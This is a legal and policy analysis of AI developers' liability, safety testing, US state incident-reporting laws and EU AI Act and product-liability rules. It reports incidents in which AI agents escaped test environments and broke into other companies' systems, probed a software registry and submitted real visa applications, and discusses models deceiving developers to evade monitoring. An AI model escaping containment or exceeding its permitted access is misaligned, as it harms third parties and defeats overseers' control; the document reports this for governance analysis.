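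One of Anthropic's public statements comes closer to a half-truth. In August the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. It is difficult to see who could sue over it, since the speed of research does not in itself injure anyone, though an investor might be the most likely claimant.

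In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and others publish such findings on varying terms.

| Assessment | What the assessors see | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
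| METR's November work on Anthropic | Extensive private data | Redact anything not already public, though METR may disclose that this happened and whether it affected important findings |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would have access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the team publishes. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, OpenAI described its arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded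 assessments* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Readers therefore had METR's conclusions but could not check them.

Redactions that bind an assessor do not bind a court, so claimants in a lawsuit could request the full version from the developer or subpoena METR for it. A confidentiality agreement would not normally defeat either request. Letting assessors read a lawyer's advice is even riskier for the developer, because sharing privileged material with an outsider can end the privilege, so developers will probably keep their legal files away from embedded assessors.

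### Does liability punish testing?

If a developer tests its chatbot, records a dangerous fault and releases it anyway, and the chatbot then injures someone, the records prove actual knowledge and may support punitive damages. A developer that never tested for the same fault can plead ignorance when its chatbot injures someone. If lawyers advise their clients accordingly, the law will produce less testing and more injuries. In the Gilead case, Justice Groban had a similar worry about early drug trials.

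*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". AI developers could do the same without cancelling any tests. They could ask testers to report scores without comments, or decide that a worrying result needs another month of study before anyone writes it down.

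A developer that tests its system, finds a fault, and then repairs it or warns people is in a much safer legal position than one that never tests or one that finds a fault and does nothing, because its records show reasonable care. Knowing about a fault creates legal risk mainly for a company that doesn't act on it.

Ignorance of a risk also protects a developer less than it seems, because *Borel* requires manufacturers to test their products and holds them to an expert's knowledge. Each published finding makes ignorance harder to plead. After OpenAI wrote about long conversations in August 2025, any competent chatbot company had reason to test how its own chatbot handled them. One company's blog post may not show the general scientific acceptance that California requires for strict liability, so this argument is stronger in negligence. Where a claimant can show that a design is defective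 without proving what the company knew, avoiding tests gains the company very little, because it is liable for the injuries either way.

Companies have sometimes asked courts to keep their internal safety reviews secret, arguing that disclosure would make the reviews less candid. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a case about an injury on a cruise ship, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine reviews done before the accident because it thought companies had enough other reasons to carry them out, including avoiding lawsuits. AI developers have similar reasons to test their models, and they also need tests to improve them and satisfy business customers. They have less reason to run optional tests for unlikely disasters, which cost money and do not help satisfy customers.

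Legislatures can do more to encourage those tests with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. One version would make test results inadmissible, which would encourage frank testing but deprive injured people of their best evidence. Another would give a defence to companies that follow a recognised standard, as Ohio has done since 2018 for some claims over data breaches. Kierans and colleagues favour federal certification, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the possible damage.

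A narrower rule would work better. A developer that tested for a danger, told the people who needed to know and acted within a reasonable time could be immune from punitive damages but would still have to compensate the injured. This would reward developers for looking for dangers without protecting those that found one and kept quiet.

### Can voluntary commitments set the standard of care?

Developers have promised safety measures that no statute requires, including tests before release, limits on dangerous models and outside review. Kierans and colleagues argue that these voluntary standards already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, regardless of what the industry usually does. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared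 with the lost cargo.

The case supports only part of their argument. It establishes that common practice in an industry does not excuse carelessness, so a developer could be negligent even if no competitor tested long conversations. But it does not make a voluntary framework a mandatory minimum for everyone. A jury may treat a framework, or a company's own safety rules, as evidence of what a careful developer would do, and the developer may argue that other measures were just as good.

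The evidence will be stronger for some risks than others. Several companies can measure how often a chatbot mishandles a conversation about suicide, so an expert witness could say what competent testing looks like. A jury would have little to compare a developer's conduct with if the risk were that humans lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that companies do not make standardised claims about it that anyone can verify.

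*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests treating the safety features a developer built into a system as a proxy for the care it took. Such evidence is harder to manipulate than a list of promises. It would still have to be combined with internal records, because an impressive set of filters is weaker evidence of care if the staff knew that one of them did not work.

Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want when the science is immature, and courts should be wary of punishing developers for having once promised more than the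 law required, since other developers would then promise nothing. But an abandoned commitment can still help a claimant, because it shows that the company had thought of the precaution and once considered it practical. This makes it harder for the company to argue later that nobody could have expected the precaution.

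## American laws that require AI developers to report dangers, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that turn some of AI developers' voluntary safety promises into legal duties and require developers to report certain serious incidents to a state agency. Congress has passed no comparable law. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the episode also involves a data breach, investors' interests, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. One rule, which protects shareholders rather than users, requires publicly traded companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

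### What SB 53 requires

The first of these laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

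The Act concerns catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
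- evade the control of its developer or user.

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm on a much smaller scale. The Tumbler Ridge attack, for example, killed eight people besides the attacker. Even a hundred suicides that a chatbot contributed to would fall outside the definition, because each would be a separate incident and would probably not involve any of the three kinds of conduct.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a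 summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest but careless statement can break the law. A violation is much easier to prove than fraud, because the state does not have to show that the developer meant to deceive, or that anyone believed the statement and was harmed as a result.

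Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

### Telling the state is not warning the public

A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services:

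- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

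The developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, since the state's form requires only the date, a plain description of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

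SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public will not normally see them. The legislature reasoned that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, lawmakers and other agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The Act does not require developers to notify their users or the people an incident endangers.

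Data breach laws in all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, as Merken and Scarcella note. A developer whose model leaks a customer's personal details may therefore have to notify the customer, but SB 53 would not require it to tell the customer if a model escaped its control.

The exemption probably would not keep a report out of a lawsuit. It limits what people can demand from the state, and California's public records law does not change the rules of discovery. An injured person could ask the developer for its own copy, which would be strong evidence of what the company knew and when. But she would first have to suspect that an incident had occurred, and a confidential report would not alert her to it.

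### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It nonetheless looks like the kind of event that a law on frontier AI should cover.

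The wording explains why. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody is known to have been killed or hurt. The damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could count as a catastrophic risk that materialised only if the law is read generously, to include small harms from a danger that might have caused a huge one. The deception category comes closest, but a model can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to find that the episode materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

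The Act therefore requires a report mostly after people have been hurt, when a warning is least useful. It probably would not cover the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, which also happened during tests, for the same reasons. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode that the Act probably would not cover. An Anthropic model was meant to fill out a practice copy of a government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Anthropic reported that episode to the government anyway.

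GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, companies whose systems the agents entered, and the developers' voluntary disclosures. It recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. Near misses are difficult to define without overwhelming a small state office with reports of trivial misbehaviour. One workable rule would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That would include the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins, but perhaps not the visa forms, which the model sent through a public website.

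Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one was a mistake. On 18 November 2026 the governor published recommendations for strengthening the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- the state, not the companies, would set minimum safety standards, and independent bodies would check models during training, development and use;
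- developers would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare tested ways to shut a model down;
- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

The legislature would have to turn most of this into law. Wider reporting would close the gap that the July incident exposed, but reports that stay confidential would still not warn anyone outside government.

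### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's definitions. They differ mainly in how soon a developer must report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended since | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit rules a year later |
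| The deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A finding that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
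| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | The same as New York |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline for New York, the same as California's, with a report due only once an incident had definitely taken place. It also reports that legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and the lower threshold for reporting.

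The event that starts the reporting deadline may matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose an engineer reads an alarming log on 1 March and the company confirms a critical incident on 20 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and has until 4 April to report it. Under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so its report could be due on 4 March, and delaying confirmation would not extend that deadline.

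The New York test falls between actual and constructive knowledge. The developer must have learned the facts but need not have accepted what they meant. A log that nobody has opened, like the record of Anthropic's January break-in, probably would not start the time limit for reporting.

Neither state's law would have required a report in July, even if it had been in force, because both use California's four categories of incident, which did not cover the event. A shorter deadline would apply only to incidents in those categories.

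Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent firm. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires this. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and published what it should have. As METR (2026) points out, the audit checks procedure, so a developer with a weak enough framework could pass with an unsafe model. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

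The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach of all three states, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a similar case for SB 53, arguing that because companies have most of the expertise, they should design the safeguards and disclose their evidence for the government to check. This approach works only if enough evidence reaches the government, and a threshold of 50 casualties makes that unlikely.

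### No duty to investigate

LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state AI laws require a report but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. After an air accident, by contrast, outside investigators look for the cause and publish what they find.

California's SB 53 allows a developer to amend its first report if it learns more, but does not require it to. The law requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redact it from documents they publish. This does not cover the logs of what a model did, the version of the model that did it, or the instructions it was following. Engineers and claimants may need all three to find the cause of an incident.

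Under general litigation rules, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for destroying any. But after a near miss with no obvious victim, a developer may not expect a lawsuit and could delete its logs on the usual schedule. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. New York could move toward such requirements without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets the state's regulator consider further reporting rules, including rules on information after an incident.

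### Can a breach of these laws prove negligence?

An injured person cannot sue for breach of the New York or Illinois Act, since both rule out a private right of action. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty. But all three laws leave existing remedies in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and try to use the breach as evidence.

Courts have long let claimants use the breach of a safety statute to help prove negligence, under a doctrine called negligence per se. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the claimant belongs to the group it protects. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. New York courts generally treat breach of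 a specific duty in a state statute as negligence in itself, while Illinois courts treat breach of a safety law only as evidence of negligence that a jury may weigh.

A late incident report would be a poor basis for such a claim. For example, a developer might lose control of a model in March, with one person hurt, and tell nobody. If the same model injured a second person in May, he would have to prove that a timely report would have protected him. That would be difficult because the Office of Emergency Services would have received the report in confidence, and SB 53 gives the Office no power to shut down a model. If California adopts the shutdown power proposed in November, claims like his would be considerably stronger.

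A developer that ignores its own framework faces a greater risk of liability. Suppose the framework promises that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, the company drops the check to save time, and a thief steals the weights and uses them in a cyberattack that cripples several hospitals. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, and the legislature was worried about cyberattacks and wanted to protect people like the hospitals' patients. The company's own promise would come close to setting the standard of care, which a voluntary commitment could not do by itself.

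Under SB 53, a company that promises more in its framework exposes itself to more liability. A developer with a vague framework might comply with the law and still be careless. The patients could then claim ordinary negligence and quote the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

Developers will argue that negligence per se would bring back the private lawsuits that New York and Illinois excluded. The argument is reasonable, and Judge Kuhl dismissed a similar claim about children's data because the privacy statute ruled it out. However, the clauses that preserve existing remedies would mean little if a claimant could not even mention the breach to a jury. The families suing over suicides gain least from these laws, because legislators wrote them to prevent a different kind of harm.

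The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, proposed that a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could therefore honestly disclose a danger, negligently fail to address it, and not be liable to the victims.

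### Whistleblowers

Staff may know about a danger long before any regulator does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

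A large developer must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what it is doing about their reports. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A company's leaders would find it hard to claim that they never knew about a report that went to the board, which could help claimants seeking punitive damages, though the legislature may not have had this effect in mind.

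The protection has several limits:

- The special rules do not cover most of the workforce. A salesperson or a product engineer who reports a violation of the law has protection under California's general whistleblower statute, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.
- They cover employees, so an outside red-teamer working on contract may have no protection.
- The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with power to fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the people in danger.
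- A danger to individual users, such as bad advice to suicidal teenagers, is not a catastrophic risk.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's whistleblower rules with the requirement in New York's RAISE Act that large developers register with the state. Illinois largely follows California, but METR notes that Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of violations, without specifying who may receive the disclosure. The amendment may protect employees who go to the press, though they would be wise to ask a lawyer before relying on it.

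### Do penalties for misleading statements make companies say less?

If regulators can fine developers for what they say about a risk, the developers' lawyers may cut every frank estimate from a blog post, because a company that publishes nothing about a risk cannot mislead anyone about it. The public would then know less than before. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than it requires, but they risk the same penalty for those optional disclosures.

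Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, a statement METR found less informative than "roughly two". California's attorney general could challenge the statement without showing that it had hurt anyone, as a private plaintiff would have to, but would first have to show that it was about catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably have a good defence. A cautious lawyer would still have advised the company not to give a figure, which would have left METR with nothing to correct.

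The objection is weaker for documents that the law requires. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, so it cannot stay silent, though it can be brief. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also protects a company that publishes an honest range that turns out to be wrong. A developer that believes a risk is between 1 and 10 per cent is safer publishing that range than calling the risk "low".

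Executives who voluntarily give interviews or write posts are the most likely to say less. Some of that loss is acceptable, since the ban should discourage vague reassurance. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for companies that report incidents early and candidly. Confidentiality has a similar purpose, because a developer will probably tell a regulator more if its competitors cannot read the report, but confidential reports do not warn the public.

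### The White House accord and federal preemption

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

In October the White House's new task force went further and said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report incidents. But the task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty. The companies' public commitments might be easier to enforce, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. A company that promised to disclose incidents and then hid one would face the same charge of deceit that the tobacco companies faced after their 1954 promise.

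State law could also help enforce the federal process. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53 on reporting. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal standard satisfies California's reporting rule, but breaks state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York would require copies of the federal reports, but California would not, so California's officials might learn less than they do now.

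Congress could instead override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Dunne recounts. That December, Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas repealed or narrowed some of their legislation, but the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would adopt much of the three states' approach nationally, have developers report safety incidents to a federal body, and preempt other state law. On 23 November, Rubenstein (2026) was still urging states in *The Myth of Inevitability* to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

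Whether a federal preemption law would also block lawsuits by injured people would depend on its wording. A clause that preempted only state statutes and regulations on frontier models would override SB 53 but leave failure-to-warn claims intact. If Congress barred every state "requirement" about AI safety, developers would cite *Cipollone* and argue that a jury's award for a missing warning is also a requirement. Deceit claims would then be more likely to survive than failure-to-warn claims, as they were for smokers.

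## European Union law, 2024 to 2026: incident reports, evidence and liability for software

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, can require a developer to file an incident report if its chatbot helped to cause a single death, even if no one lost control of the model. The new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation and ask a court for the maker's test results.

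### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*).

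The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the rules on general-purpose AI, sets a number of days for reporting, which the Act does not.

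| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code also expects developers to look for incidents in police reports, the news and social media, so a company would find it hard to claim it was unaware of a death that newspapers had linked to its chatbot. If a suicide like Adam Raine's happened in Europe and the model was subject to these rules, the developer would probably have to report it within ten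 days, whereas SB 53 would not cover it.

A developer that denies its chatbot caused a death has a reason not to report it. To reduce that reluctance, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A claimant who obtained the report could still use the facts in it.

Unlike the American state laws, the Code also requires an investigation. Developers must update their report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including what the user typed and what the model wrote. Developers must keep the records for at least five years. They must mention near misses that seem connected to a real incident, but do not have to report a near miss on its own.

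Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the Code and Meta refused, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, from the civil society project CADE. Anthropic also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

None of these rules requires a developer to warn the public about an incident. The AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential, and developers that follow the Code publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to disclose to users that they are AI, but not that their safeguards may fail.

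Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model's developer to give companies that build products on the model documents explaining its capabilities and limits. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes an exception for free open-source models without systemic risk. The Act's minimum list for these documents consists mostly of technical details, such as the model's architecture, input formats and licence. It does not include safety test results, which go to the AI Office. A developer could supply every item on the list and leave out a worrying red-team report, but it would struggle to argue that it had explained the model's limits.

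Article 73 separately requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so in practice there will be little to report under Article 73 before then. It did not delay Article 55.

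### The Commission's first cases

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

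OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not require it to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had not formally reported two other episodes. In the first, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May 2026 and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. In the second, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

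The forum is probably not a serious incident, because it did not clearly cause any of the harms in the definition. Whether RubyGems is one depends on what the agents did, and the best evidence of that is in OpenAI's own logs. A developer therefore often has to decide whether an incident is serious using evidence that nobody else has seen. The decision is harder because the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, although the Code does. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents.

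In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their models' break-ins because it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which people familiar with the matter expected to open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

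Both companies can argue that the Act exempts research and that the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. *Recital 115* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also refers to serious incidents that "the development or use of the model causes". But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override an exemption. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model in the test was already on the market, because the testing exemption concerns models that are not yet on the market. Whether the exemption applies also matters to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

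In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Office depends too much on developers' own ideas of what is safe and when to stop testing, and that no one requires developers to disclose those choices. The Code partly meets this objection by requiring signatories to keep a record of their key decisions about risk and show it to the Office on request, but the public will not see that record.

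### Software as a product

Fines go to the authorities, so an injured person needs a different law to claim compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, and its preamble extends this to software used as an online service. In San Francisco, Judge Schulman has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

The preamble also says that information is not a product, which gives developers an argument much like Judge Sneed's in the mushroom case. In 2021, in *KRONE-Verlag*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information and not a product. The claimant's better argument is that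 the defect is in the software, which, unlike a newspaper, writes new advice for each user.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant need not prove that the maker was careless or knew of the danger. Failure to warn is not a separate claim, but the court considers labels and instructions when deciding whether a product is defective, along with its design, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A claimant can recover for death, physical injury or "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a diagnosed psychosis would count but ordinary distress would not.

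Makers of most goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but a software maker cannot do so while it still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. It is liable for a faulty update and for failing to provide one that safety required. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore remains responsible for the chatbot's safety as long as people can use it. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

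Two other rules would weaken defences that OpenAI has raised in America. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability, so terms of use that shift the risk to the user would not protect the developer. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can. If a defective model makes another company's app defective, the victim can generally sue both companies for the full amount.

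The directive covers products first placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still governs earlier products. Claimants may argue that a substantial update turns an old chatbot into a new product, and courts will have to decide how large the update must be.

Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and Austria looks certain to be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, though consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has passed its own law, so an Austrian injured by a new chatbot in January could not rely on it directly against the developer. Judges would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible,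 and the injured person might be able to sue the state for any loss caused by the delay.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The new power to order disclosure is a considerable change, because most of continental Europe has nothing like American discovery. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets. Under the directive, courts must also presume part of the claimant's case in five situations.

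| What has to be shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker did not disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

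The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. To use the one for complex technology, the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. That is easier than meeting the usual standard in countries such as Germany and Austria, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact. Lawyers will argue about whether a breach of Article 55 counts as breaking a safety rule. Developers can say that the article concerns dangers to society as a whole and was not written to protect an individual user from bad advice.

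### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A maker is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Knowledge that becomes available after launch also counts while the maker still controls the product. The defence resembles the one in *Anderson* but is narrower than California's test, which depends on what scientists generally accepted. In 1997 the Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the 1985 directive and held that even the most advanced knowledge counts if it was accessible at the time.

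This defence is almost hopeless if the developer's own internal test found the defect. If its red team found a fault in March, the fault was discoverable by then, and probably earlier if the testers used well-known methods. The developer might say that its unpublished result was not part of accessible science, but it would then be arguing that nobody could have discovered a fault its own staff had found.

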